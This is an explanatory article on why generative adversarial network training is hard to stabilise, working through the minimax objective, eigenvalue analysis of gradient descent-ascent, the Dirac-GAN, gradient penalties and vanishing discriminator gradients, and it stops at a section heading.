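# Why adversarial training is hard to stabilise, and which tasks can be solved with closed-form or classical optimisation instead

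## What is adversarial training, and what would count as stable?

Adversarial training is a way to build a generative model: a program that produces new images, sounds or vectors resembling a collection of real ones. It involves two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator takes a sample and returns a score for how real it looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones, and over the same period adjusts the generator to make that separation fail. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the scheme in 2014 as the generative adversarial network, or GAN. (The phrase "adversarial training" also names the practice of training a classifier on deliberately perturbed inputs so that it becomes robust to them; from here on it has the GAN sense.)

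Adversarial training is attractive because a discriminator needs only samples. A typical generator can't be trained by the standard method of maximising the likelihood of the data, because the probability it assigns to a given photograph can't be computed. But adversarial training has to find the equilibrium of a game, which Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes as harder than minimising a function.

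GANs were the state of the art in image generation in the late 2010s. According to the Princeton textbook *Theory of Deep Learning*, diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step, have since largely replaced them for this task. Learned adversaries are still used elsewhere. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) lists optimisation and stability problems among the known weaknesses of GANs and describes flow matching, a newer relative of diffusion, as stable to train.

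### The 2014 objective

Write $p$ for the probability density of the real data and $q$ for the density of the generator's output. The generator $G$ maps a random input $z$ to a sample $G(z)$, and the discriminator $D$ maps a sample to a number between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when real samples score near 1, and the second is high when generated samples score near 0. With the generator held fixed, maximising $V$ therefore means fitting an ordinary two-class classifier. When one player minimises an objective that the other maximises, the problem is called a min-max problem. Its solution is an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own.

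To find the best discriminator for a fixed generator, write both expectations as one integral,

$$V(D,G) = \int \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

The value of $D$ at one point has no effect on the integrand anywhere else, so each point is its own small maximisation. Setting the derivative of $p\log d + q\log(1-d)$ to zero gives $p/d = q/(1-d)$, and hence

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

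*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) interprets this formula as a conditional probability. If a fair coin decides whether to draw a real sample (heads) or a generated one (tails), $D^*(x)$ is the probability that the coin came up heads, given that the draw was $x$. Where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, $D^*(x) = 0.75$.

Now put $D^*$ back into the objective. With $m = (p+q)/2$ for the average of the two densities, $p/(p+q)$ equals $p/(2m)$, and each of the two logarithms gives up a $\log 2$:

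$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \int p\log(p/m)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence JS is the mean of the two KL terms. JS is zero only when the two distributions coincide and reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when they do not overlap. In theory, then, a perfect discriminator reduces the game to a single minimisation, in which the generator minimises a measure of the distance between $p$ and $q$. The optimum is $q = p$, where $D^*$ is one half everywhere.

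### What happens in practice

Real training replaces expectations over densities with averages over samples, which can badly distort the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Zhao gives the example of a high-dimensional Gaussian and a finite set of points drawn from it. The divergence between the two is $\log 2$, the maximum, because one is continuous and the other sits on finitely many points. A discriminator with no limits could memorise the training set and reject everything else, including genuine new data. *Theory of Deep Learning* gives a two-sample version, in which a network somewhat larger than $d^3$ can tell apart two sets of $d^3$ points drawn from the same $d$-dimensional Gaussian. In actual GAN training, the discriminator usually keeps some advantage to the end.

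Discriminators prevent this memorisation because they are finite. Zhao presents a theorem that when the number of samples is large compared with the number of discriminator parameters, the distance a restricted discriminator measures on samples is close to the one it would measure on the full distributions. But a restricted discriminator detects only the differences it can express, and a generator can remove all of those while still leaving out part of the data, a failure known as mode collapse. The 2014 convergence argument also doesn't apply to finite networks. It assumes that both players update their functions directly, as Goodfellow's tutorial acknowledges, but real players update network weights, and the objective is not convex in those weights.

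Then there is the inner maximisation, which nobody carries out in full before each change to the generator. The usual substitute is gradient descent-ascent. With $\varphi$ for the discriminator's parameters, $\theta$ for the generator's and $\eta$ for the step size, training repeats

$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \eta\,\nabla_\varphi V, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta V,$$

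either at once or in turn. Practice varies on the ratio. Goodfellow's preference in late 2016 was one simultaneous step for each player, while Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), took five discriminator steps for every generator step. Most implementations also give the generator a cost of its own, $-\log D(G(z))$, which supplies stronger gradients when the discriminator is confident. The two players then no longer share one objective.

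Each generator step treats the current discriminator as fixed, whereas the min-max formula re-optimises the discriminator for every generator. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) points out that alternating updates therefore depart from the min-max problem, and that the vast majority of theoretical analyses ignore this difference. The derivation above identifies the best possible end point but, as Zhao warns, does not show that alternating training is stable.

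### Four meanings of "stable"

People who call GAN training unstable have different complaints in mind, and a method can do well on one count and badly on another.

One complaint is that the parameters never settle. In ordinary training, they settle at a minimum of the loss. The equivalent in a game is a local equilibrium, where each player's loss is at a local minimum given the other's parameters. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) showed that training can settle at points that don't meet this condition. The paper stacks the gradients of the two players' losses into one vector field $v$. A point is stable under training if $v$ is zero there and every eigenvalue of its Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) has a positive real part, so that small gradient steps started nearby lead back to the point. If the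 eigenvalues have imaginary parts, the path spirals towards the point.

A point can pass that test without being an equilibrium. One analogy is a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle stands still but stays trapped at the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough. In a GAN, the discriminator's updates act like the rotation. Berard and colleagues trained two GAN formulations on a mixture of Gaussians, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Training settled at saddle points of the generator's loss, where the generator could still have lowered its loss, yet the models performed very well. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reports the same pattern on digits and celebrity faces. It also reports that training the generator alone from the converged point lowered its loss but made its output worse. "The parameters converge"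 should therefore mean only that they settle, not necessarily at an equilibrium.

A practitioner is more likely to ask whether a second run will work as well as the first. A run's seed fixes its random starting point, and the spread of results across seeds measures how predictable the method is. That takes a score. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the one that most image papers report, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a pretrained classifier, fits a Gaussian to each set of internal features, with means $\mu, \mu'$ and covariances $\Sigma, \Sigma'$, and takes the distance between the two Gaussians, lower being better:

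$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\mu'\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big).$$

The same paper repeated each image experiment eight times. With a standard convolutional GAN and one learning rate for both the generator and the discriminator, every run on the face and bedroom data sets eventually diverged.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) is the largest early measurement of how much GAN results vary between random seeds. It compared seven GAN losses on four image data sets, searched 100 settings for each combination, and retrained the best setting with 50 seeds. In 26 of the 28 combinations, the standard deviation of FID was roughly 2 to 9 per cent of the mean. In the other two, it was about 25 per cent for one loss on MNIST and about 55 per cent for another on CIFAR-10 (87.1 ± 47.5). These figures exclude outlier runs, which were usually severe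 mode collapses or training failures.

Scores also vary between training runs when there is no adversary. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of an image model by flow matching, a regression on noisy images, changing only the seed. Mean FID per copy ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 1.3 per cent. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing fresh samples from one trained model, so an error bar from resampling alone misses most of the variation. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2017, since the data, networks and budgets all differ. The older study, by Lucic and colleagues, includes a closer control, a variational autoencoder, which has no adversary. Its spread was about 2 to 7 per cent, much like that of the GANs. Moderate variation among successful runs is therefore a poor sign of adversarial trouble,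 for which the collapsed and failed runs are better evidence.

A generator can have low spread and still omit the same half of the data every time. Coverage, whether the output includes the full variety of the data, therefore needs its own check, and FID gives only a partial one. When Lucic and colleagues built sample sets from only some of the ten classes in a data set, FID changed sharply. But FID combines coverage and image quality in one number, and a generator that had stored the training images would score perfectly. They therefore built a toy data set of greyscale triangles, where the distance from any image to the nearest true triangle can be computed. Precision is the share of generated images close to a true triangle. Recall is the share of held-out triangles that the generator can closely reproduce after a search for the best input $z$. Many of the models had trouble scoring well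 on both, even on this simple data set.

The last complaint is that the training curve may not show whether a GAN is improving. In ordinary training, a falling loss means progress, and a flat one means that training has finished or something is wrong. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou tested whether GAN losses can be read the same way, using 64-by-64-pixel pictures of bedrooms. From the discriminator's loss they computed an estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With a convolutional generator, the pictures improved while the estimate stayed level or rose, often close to its maximum of $\log 2$. Their own method replaces the discriminator with a critic, whose score is not a probability, and estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. That estimate fell as the pictures improved, and in a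 failed run neither changed. They judged picture quality by eye, and the scale of the estimate depends on the critic, so it is useful for monitoring one model but poor for comparing two with different critics.

### Closed form and classical optimisation

A problem has a closed-form solution when a formula or a standard matrix decomposition gives the answer without iterative training. Classical optimisation is the wider category of well-understood procedures with a single objective. It includes k-means clustering; singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into rotations and scalings; and linear assignment, which finds the one-to-one matching between two sets with the lowest total weight.

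Least squares belongs to both. Given a matrix of inputs $X$ and a vector of targets $y$, it looks for the weights $w$ that minimise $\|Xw-y\|^2$. The gradient is $2X^\top(Xw-y)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

provided that the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, and because the cost is convex this is the global minimum. There is no seed, no learning rate and no decision about when to stop. A second run returns the same weights up to rounding, and the loss is the quality measure, at least for someone who cares about squared error. Not every classical method is that tidy: k-means can end in different places from different starts, though each of its steps lowers the same cost, or leaves it unchanged.

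Least squares does not help with coverage, because it returns the average when one input has several equally good outputs. Shirvani attributes the blurry images of variational autoencoders to a squared-error term of this kind. A discriminator would immediately reject such an average.

The optimal discriminator also has a closed form, $p/(p+q)$, but it can't be computed directly because neither density is known, so a GAN trains a network to approximate it. When the adversary is more restricted, as in robust regression, its best response can depend only on known quantities, and a formula then replaces the inner maximisation.

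## Why do the two networks circle instead of settling?

Gradient descent-ascent fails even on a game where each player controls a single number. One player picks $x$ to make $f(x,y)=xy$ small, and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, because if $y$ is nonzero, the first player can lower the product without limit by moving $x$, and if $x$ is nonzero, the second player can raise it without limit by moving $y$. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) arrive at this game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* by making both the generator and the critic of a Wasserstein GAN linear. The objective is then a product of the two players' parameters, and $xy$ is its simplest case.

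### Three update rules on one game

Start at $(1,0)$ with step size $\eta=0.1$. The slope of $xy$ in the $x$ direction is $y$, and in the $y$ direction it is $x$. If both players move at once, each step is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

The first step leads to $(1,\,0.1)$ and the second to $(0.99,\,0.2)$. Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the cross terms and gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step, wherever the players are. After 100 steps it is 2.70, so the distance has grown from 1 to 1.64, and the players have circled the solution a little more than one and a half times. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it. With $\eta=0.1$ the distance grows by about 37 per cent per lap, and with $\eta=0.01$ by about 3 per cent.

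When the players take turns, $y$ responds to the new $x$. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved that alternating steps keep a certain quantity constant. In this game it is $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$, which stays at its starting value of 1. All the points therefore lie on a nearly circular ellipse, between 0.98 and 1.03 from the solution. The players orbit forever at any step size below 2.

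Bailey and colleagues explain the difference with the physics of orbits. With infinitely small steps, the players would travel round an exact circle, in the way that a frictionless pendulum conserves its energy. A simultaneous step follows the tangent to that circle and so ends slightly outside it. Alternating steps coincide with leapfrog integration, a standard way of simulating systems that conserve energy. (Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics*, describe alternating steps on this game as spiralling outwards, but the conserved quantity rules that out.)

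The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, does reach the solution. Each player takes a trial step, computes the slopes there, then uses those slopes to take the real step from the starting point. From $(1,0)$ the trial point is $(1,\,0.1)$, where the slopes are 0.1 and 1, so the real step leads to $(0.99,\,0.1)$. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4=0.9901$, so after 100 steps the distance has fallen from 1 to 0.61. Each step needs two gradient computations instead of one.

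### What the eigenvalues measure

The same calculation works near an equilibrium of any smooth game. Let $v$ be the direction in which the parameters move: minus the gradient for the player who minimises, plus the gradient for the player who maximises. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $v$ at the equilibrium. A simultaneous step multiplies a small displacement by $I+\eta J$, so each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $J$ becomes an eigenvalue $1+\eta\mu$ of the update. If all of these have absolute value below 1, training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges to it. If any has absolute value above 1, training generally does not. (Berard and colleagues, in the test described earlier, let $v$ point uphill on the losses, so their stable points had positive real parts. Here stability requires negative ones.)

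For $xy$,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu=\pm i.$$

A negative real eigenvalue of the Jacobian pulls the parameters inwards, whereas an imaginary one only rotates them. For an eigenvalue of $i$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the corresponding component by $1+\eta i$. The absolute value of this factor is $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which exceeds 1 for every step size, so each step moves the parameters outwards. Ordinary loss minimisation can't produce imaginary eigenvalues, because its Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of a single function, which is symmetric and therefore has only real eigenvalues.

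The other two rules change the update's eigenvalues. Extragradient turns $1+\eta\mu$ into $1+\eta\mu+\eta^2\mu^2$, and for $\mu=i$ the extra term is $-\eta^2$, which pulls the iterates slightly inward. Alternating steps give an update matrix with determinant 1 whose two eigenvalues are complex conjugates, so both have absolute value 1.

| Update rule, $\eta=0.1$ | Eigenvalues of the update | Absolute value | Distance after 100 steps |
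|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $1\pm0.1i$ | 1.0050 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | $0.995\pm0.0999i$ | 1 | 1.02 |
| Extragradient | $0.99\pm0.1i$ | 0.9950 | 0.61 |

Most games have some inward pull as well as rotation. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, showed that for eigenvalues $\mu=-a+bi$ with $a>0$, simultaneous steps converge locally only if

$$\eta<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}$$

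for every eigenvalue. Training can therefore go wrong in two ways. If $a$ is zero, no step size works. If $a$ is small beside $b$, only tiny steps work, and each of them makes very little progress. With $a=0.01$ and $b=1$, the limit is about 0.02.

They then looked for this pattern in a real but very small GAN. The data were eight narrow Gaussians arranged on a circle, and each network had four hidden layers of 16 units. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues were very close to the imaginary axis. With simultaneous training, the generator's output jumped from one Gaussian to another for 20,000 steps without converging.

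### The Dirac-GAN

Those measurements don't show whether imaginary eigenvalues are a general feature of GANs or specific to one experiment. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) addressed this question in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with an example small enough to solve by hand. The data set is a single point at 0. The generator has one parameter $\theta$ and always outputs the point $\theta$. The discriminator is the linear function $D(x)=\varphi x$, with one parameter $\varphi$. The example is called the Dirac-GAN because a probability distribution concentrated on one point is a Dirac distribution.

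Let $D$ be the discriminator's raw score, before any conversion to a probability, and let $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$. The 2014 objective is then the average of $f(D(x))$ over real samples plus the average of $f(-D(x))$ over generated ones. For the Dirac-GAN this is

$$V(\theta,\varphi)=f(0)+f(-\varphi\theta).$$

The generator moves down this objective and the discriminator moves up it, which gives

$$\dot\theta=f'(-\varphi\theta)\,\varphi,\qquad \dot\varphi=-f'(-\varphi\theta)\,\theta,$$

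where the dots stand for rates of change with very small steps. (The 2018 paper gives $D$ the opposite sign, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.) At the equilibrium $\theta=\varphi=0$, the Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&f'(0)\\-f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu=\pm f'(0)\,i.$$

For this $f$, $f'(0)=\tfrac12$. The eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as in the game $xy$.

Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data point. The discriminator learns to give higher scores further left, so the generator moves left. While $\theta$ stays positive, the discriminator keeps steepening its slope, so the slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data. The generator overshoots, the discriminator reverses its slope, and the same thing happens on the other side. Even a generator placed exactly on the data point moves away if the slope is not zero, because training the discriminator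 at $\theta=0$ doesn't flatten the slope.

In the limit of very small steps, $\theta^2+\varphi^2$ stays constant, and with simultaneous steps of any size it grows. Mescheder and colleagues also found that alternating training cycles stably, and they proved that taking extra discriminator steps per generator step leaves the eigenvalues on the unit circle or pushes some outside it. The linear discriminator is powerful enough, since with the best possible $\varphi$ for each $\theta$ the objective equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence up to constants. The networks circle because the generator follows gradients from a discriminator that is never optimal for the current $\theta$.

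The generator's alternative cost, $-\log D(G(z))$, gives the same eigenvalues at the equilibrium, but the supplement to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* proves that the parameters do converge with this cost if the steps are infinitely small. Purely imaginary eigenvalues alone therefore don't determine whether training converges in the limit of small steps. The distance to the equilibrium falls only as $1/\sqrt t$, so each halving takes roughly three times as long as all the training before it. Simultaneous steps of any fixed size still fail to converge.

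### How a gradient penalty damps the rotation

What the Dirac-GAN lacks is anything that flattens the discriminator once the generator has arrived. A gradient penalty supplies it by charging the discriminator for the steepness of its score. The R1 penalty measures steepness at real samples and the R2 penalty at generated ones:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2.$$

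Mescheder and colleagues proposed both as simpler versions of an earlier penalty by Roth and colleagues. A linear discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so in the Dirac-GAN both equal $\gamma\varphi^2/2$. The discriminator's motion gains a term $-\gamma\varphi$, and

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&f'(0)\\-f'(0)&-\gamma\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

Any positive $\gamma$ makes both real parts negative. Eliminating $\varphi$ near the equilibrium shows why:

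$$\ddot\theta+\gamma\dot\theta+f'(0)^2\,\theta=0.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction $\gamma$. The penalty provides the friction, so each swing is smaller than the last instead of continuing at the same size forever. For $\gamma=0.2$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.1\pm0.49i$, and each lap ends about 28 per cent as far from the equilibrium as it began.

Increasing the penalty weight $\gamma$ helps only up to a point. The rotation disappears at $\gamma=2|f'(0)|$, which is 1 here, and both eigenvalues are then $-0.5$. At $\gamma=4$ they are about $-0.06$ and $-3.9$. The penalty then keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets almost no signal and moves towards the data about eight times more slowly than at $\gamma=1$. If $\gamma$ is too small, the limit on step size returns. Below the critical value, simultaneous steps must be smaller than $\gamma/f'(0)^2$,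 or $4\gamma$ here, so a penalty weight of 0.001 would require steps below 0.004.

### Data with a density and data on a thin surface

A year before the Dirac-GAN appeared, Nagarajan and Kolter proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) that the original GAN converges locally without a penalty. Both results are correct. The 2017 proof relies on an assumption about the data that the Dirac-GAN violates.

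Nagarajan and Kolter consider an equilibrium where the generator matches the data exactly and the discriminator scores every sample 0. Such an equilibrium is not obviously stable. Even with a linear generator and a linear discriminator, the objective can be concave in the generator's parameters, which is the wrong shape for a player who minimises. At the equilibrium itself, though, the Jacobian has a simple form. With the discriminator's parameters first,

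$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2f''(0)K_{DD}&f'(0)K_{DG}\\-f'(0)K_{DG}^\top&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The generator's block is zero because all generators do equally well when the discriminator scores everything 0, so the generator has no pull of its own toward or away from equilibrium. The matrix $K_{DD}$ measures how much the scores of real samples change when the discriminator's parameters change, and $K_{DG}$ measures how the two players affect each other. For the original loss, $f''(0)=-\tfrac14$, so the top-left block damps the discriminator's motion. This damping is enough to make both players settle, provided that the generator can't move without affecting the discriminator. *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (2023) later generalised this result by showing that curvature in only some directions is generically enough for local convergence in min-max games.

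The proof needs four conditions:

- The generator can reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator then scores it 0 everywhere.
- $f''(0)$ is negative and $f'(0)$ is not zero.
- A small change in either player's parameters either has no effect on the equilibrium or shows up in the curvature.
- All generators close to the equilibrium produce samples in the same region as the data.

The last condition holds when the data have a density over the whole space. In the Dirac-GAN, the slightest change in $\theta$ moves the output off the data. The score at the data point is also 0 for every $\varphi$, so $K_{DD}=0$ and there is no friction.

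High-dimensional data can have the same problem if they lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as natural images may. The discriminator's score can then slope perpendicular to the surface without changing any real sample's score. Nothing in the objective removes this slope, and the generator follows it off the surface. The problem is milder when the data have a density but stay very close to such a surface, as the eight narrow Gaussians do. The eigenvalues are then near the imaginary axis.

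Instance noise adds Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples, which gives thin data a density. In the Dirac-GAN, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ changes $K_{DD}$ from 0 to $\sigma^2$. At the equilibrium, this has the same effect as an R1 penalty with $\gamma=\sigma^2/2$.

The Wasserstein GAN drops the logarithm and uses $f(t)=t$, so $f''(0)=0$ and the friction block vanishes for any data. Nagarajan and Kolter show that training can then circle indefinitely. In their example, the data is spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, the generator scales its input by a single number, and the discriminator is proportional to $x^2$. The original GAN converges in this setup, but the Wasserstein GAN keeps circling.

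Mescheder and colleagues collected the results for nine methods. Their "general case" allows thin surfaces.

| Method | What it changes | Converges locally if data have a density | Converges locally in the general case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | – | yes | no |
| Wasserstein GAN | linear loss, limit on the critic's slope | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | penalty drawing the critic's slope towards a fixed nonzero value | no | no |
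| DRAGAN | a related penalty, also not centred on zero | yes | no |
| Instance noise | noise on all samples | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimisation | penalty on both players' gradients | yes | yes |
| Roth and colleagues' penalty | weighted slope penalty at real and generated samples | yes | yes |
| R1 | slope penalty at real samples | yes | yes |
| R2 | slope penalty at generated samples | yes | yes |

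The Dirac-GAN settles only when the discriminator is flat, but WGAN-GP penalises slopes that differ from 1, which keeps pushing the discriminator away from flatness. The two negative results for Wasserstein critics assume a fixed number of critic steps per generator step. Mescheder and colleagues note that training might well converge if the critic were kept exactly optimal.

A "no" in the table means someone has found a counterexample, not that the method always fails. WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, and the original GAN can have stable equilibria on thin data if its discriminator is flexible enough. In the Dirac-GAN, adding an $x^2$ term to the discriminator is enough, because with the right sign the score falls off on both sides of the data point and holds the generator in place. Mescheder and colleagues also compared five training methods on four simple two-dimensional shapes, using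 six network architectures and the best settings for each method. R1 and R2 performed only slightly better than WGAN-GP and training without a penalty.

A theorem supports the positive entries for R1 and R2. It drops the requirement that nearby generators cover the same region as the data, but still assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from a perfect generator. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, both simultaneous and alternating training converge locally if the learning rate is small enough, and the error shrinks at least geometrically.

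### Other ways to move the eigenvalues

Optimism gets most of the benefit of extragradient from one gradient computation per step. Each player doubles its current gradient and subtracts the previous one:

$$x_t=x_{t-1}-2\eta\nabla f(x_{t-1})+\eta\nabla f(x_{t-2}),$$

with the signs reversed for the player who maximises. Daskalakis and colleagues describe this as a rough kind of reverse momentum, since it undoes part of the previous move. On $xy$ with $\eta=0.1$, a formula in *Interaction Matters* (2018) puts the larger eigenvalue of the update at 0.9949 in absolute value, practically the same as extragradient. Earlier theory had mostly covered the average of all the points visited. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that on games of this product form the last point itself ends up close to an equilibrium. That matters for a GAN, because averaging network weights has no such guarantee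 outside convex-concave problems, where the objective is convex for one player and concave for the other.

Ordinary momentum makes matters worse on $xy$, but momentum with a negative coefficient can help. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026) proved in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* that it converges from any starting point on general convex-concave problems.

Consensus optimisation, proposed in *The Numerics of GANs*, adds a penalty on the size of the joint gradient, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|v\|^2$, to both players' losses. The Jacobian changes from $J$ to $J-\gamma J^\top J$, which moves the Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues from $\pm f'(0)i$ to $-\gamma f'(0)^2\pm f'(0)i$. The players still rotate at the same speed, but they now spiral inwards. On the eight Gaussians, consensus optimisation converged smoothly where simultaneous training had not. However, $\|v\|^2$ can have minima that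 are not equilibria of the game, and in deep networks the penalty can attract training to them. Nagarajan and Kolter add a related term to the generator's objective alone, penalising only the discriminator's gradient. This makes the Wasserstein GAN locally stable under similar conditions.

Unequal learning rates don't make simultaneous updates on $xy$ converge. If $x$ moves with rate $\alpha$ and $y$ with rate $\beta$, the eigenvalues of the update are $1\pm i\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$. Their absolute value, $\sqrt{1+\alpha\beta}$, exceeds 1 for all positive rates, so the updates spiral outward. In a Dirac-GAN with a penalty, the penalty damps the rotation, and a discriminator that learns $r$ times faster has $r$ times the damping. Heusel and colleagues had proved convergence for two learning rates on the assumption that the best discriminator changes continuously with the generator. The Dirac-GAN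 without the penalty violates this assumption, and Mescheder and colleagues found that separate rates did not help it converge.

The formula has a loophole, since $\alpha\beta$ can be negative. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, let each player sometimes step backwards. On $xy$ from $(1,0)$, $x$ first takes a normal step and $y$ a backward one, which leads to $(1,\,-0.1)$. They then swap roles and reach $(0.99,\,0)$. Each pair of steps shrinks the distance to the origin by 1 per cent, so after 100 single steps it is 0.605, about what extragradient achieves with twice as many gradient computations. This overturned a belief dating from the 1970s that plain descent-ascent can't solve such problems. Shugart and Altschuler compare the method to parallel parking, where going forwards and backwards at different angles moves a car sideways.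 With nonlinear gradients and a modified schedule, a pair of steps approximates one step of consensus optimisation.

Adding friction to the generator also helps the two networks settle. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) pulls the generator towards a running average of its past versions, and shows that in the Dirac-GAN a pull of any positive strength gives all the eigenvalues negative real parts.

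### What local convergence leaves unproved

A local theorem applies to training that is already close to a good equilibrium. It doesn't establish how close training must be, or whether networks that start from random weights ever get that close. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that their analysis doesn't establish that a suitable equilibrium exists either. Poor equilibria may also exist, and the theorems don't rule out training settling at one.

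The assumption that the generator can match the data exactly is also strong. Nagarajan and Kolter drop it, but only for discriminators that are linear in their parameters. Mescheder and colleagues left the case where the generator cannot match the data exactly to future work, along with the effect of training on a finite number of samples.

Training that converges in theory at "small enough" learning rates can also fail in practice, because the limit shrinks with the friction and nobody knows the eigenvalues of a large network in advance. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) analysed a simplified GAN whose discriminator is a kernel function, which compares samples by their distance. Changing the learning rates, the regularisation or the width of the kernel moved the system abruptly between converging,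 oscillating and diverging.

The stronger guarantees for optimism, extragradient and steps with changing signs apply to convex-concave problems, but GAN objectives are not convex-concave even when both networks are linear. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that, outside that class, optimism and the other variants of gradient descent may settle at a point that is not even a local solution of the min-max problem.

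## Why can a good discriminator leave the generator with nothing to learn from?

The Dirac-GAN circles because its generator follows a discriminator that is never optimal for the current output. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step, as the 2014 theory assumes, does not solve the problem, because the generator then receives too small a gradient to learn from. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed this in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero, even against the 25-pass generator, whose pictures were remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100 per cent in fewer than 50 steps. As the discriminator improved, the gradient that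 the 2014 objective passes to the generator shrank, in one case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps.

### Thin surfaces and perfect discriminators

A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 colour picture outputs a list of 12,288 numbers. However the network transforms its input, its possible outputs form a set with at most 100 dimensions, so they have no volume in the space of all such pictures. Arjovsky and Bottou prove this for the usual kinds of network layer and cite strong evidence that real images also lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

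Two such surfaces barely overlap. Two curves in a plane typically cross at isolated points, and two sheets in a room typically cross along a line. They can share more than that only if they line up exactly, and an arbitrarily small random shift breaks the alignment. The crossing has zero probability under either distribution, so there is a discriminator that scores practically every real sample 1 and practically every generated sample 0.

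That discriminator gives the generator no gradient at the generated samples. Its output can't go below 0, so a smooth discriminator that reaches 0 at a generated sample must be flat there. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same problem. Wherever $p$ is positive, $q$ is zero, so the average density $m$ is $p/2$ there and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\log 2$. The same holds for $q$. The divergence is therefore $\log 2$ whether the surfaces are far apart or almost touching, so it doesn't show the generator how to bring them closer.

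A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. Suppose its values and slopes differ from the perfect ones by less than $\varepsilon$ in total. Arjovsky and Bottou show that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound comes from the chain rule: the gradient is the discriminator's slope, at most $\varepsilon$, times the response of the outputs, divided by $1-D$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gradient is below about 0.01. A practitioner therefore has to guess how much discriminator training is enough. With too little, the discriminator is a poor guide to the divergence, and with too much the gradient disappears.

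### Two parallel lines

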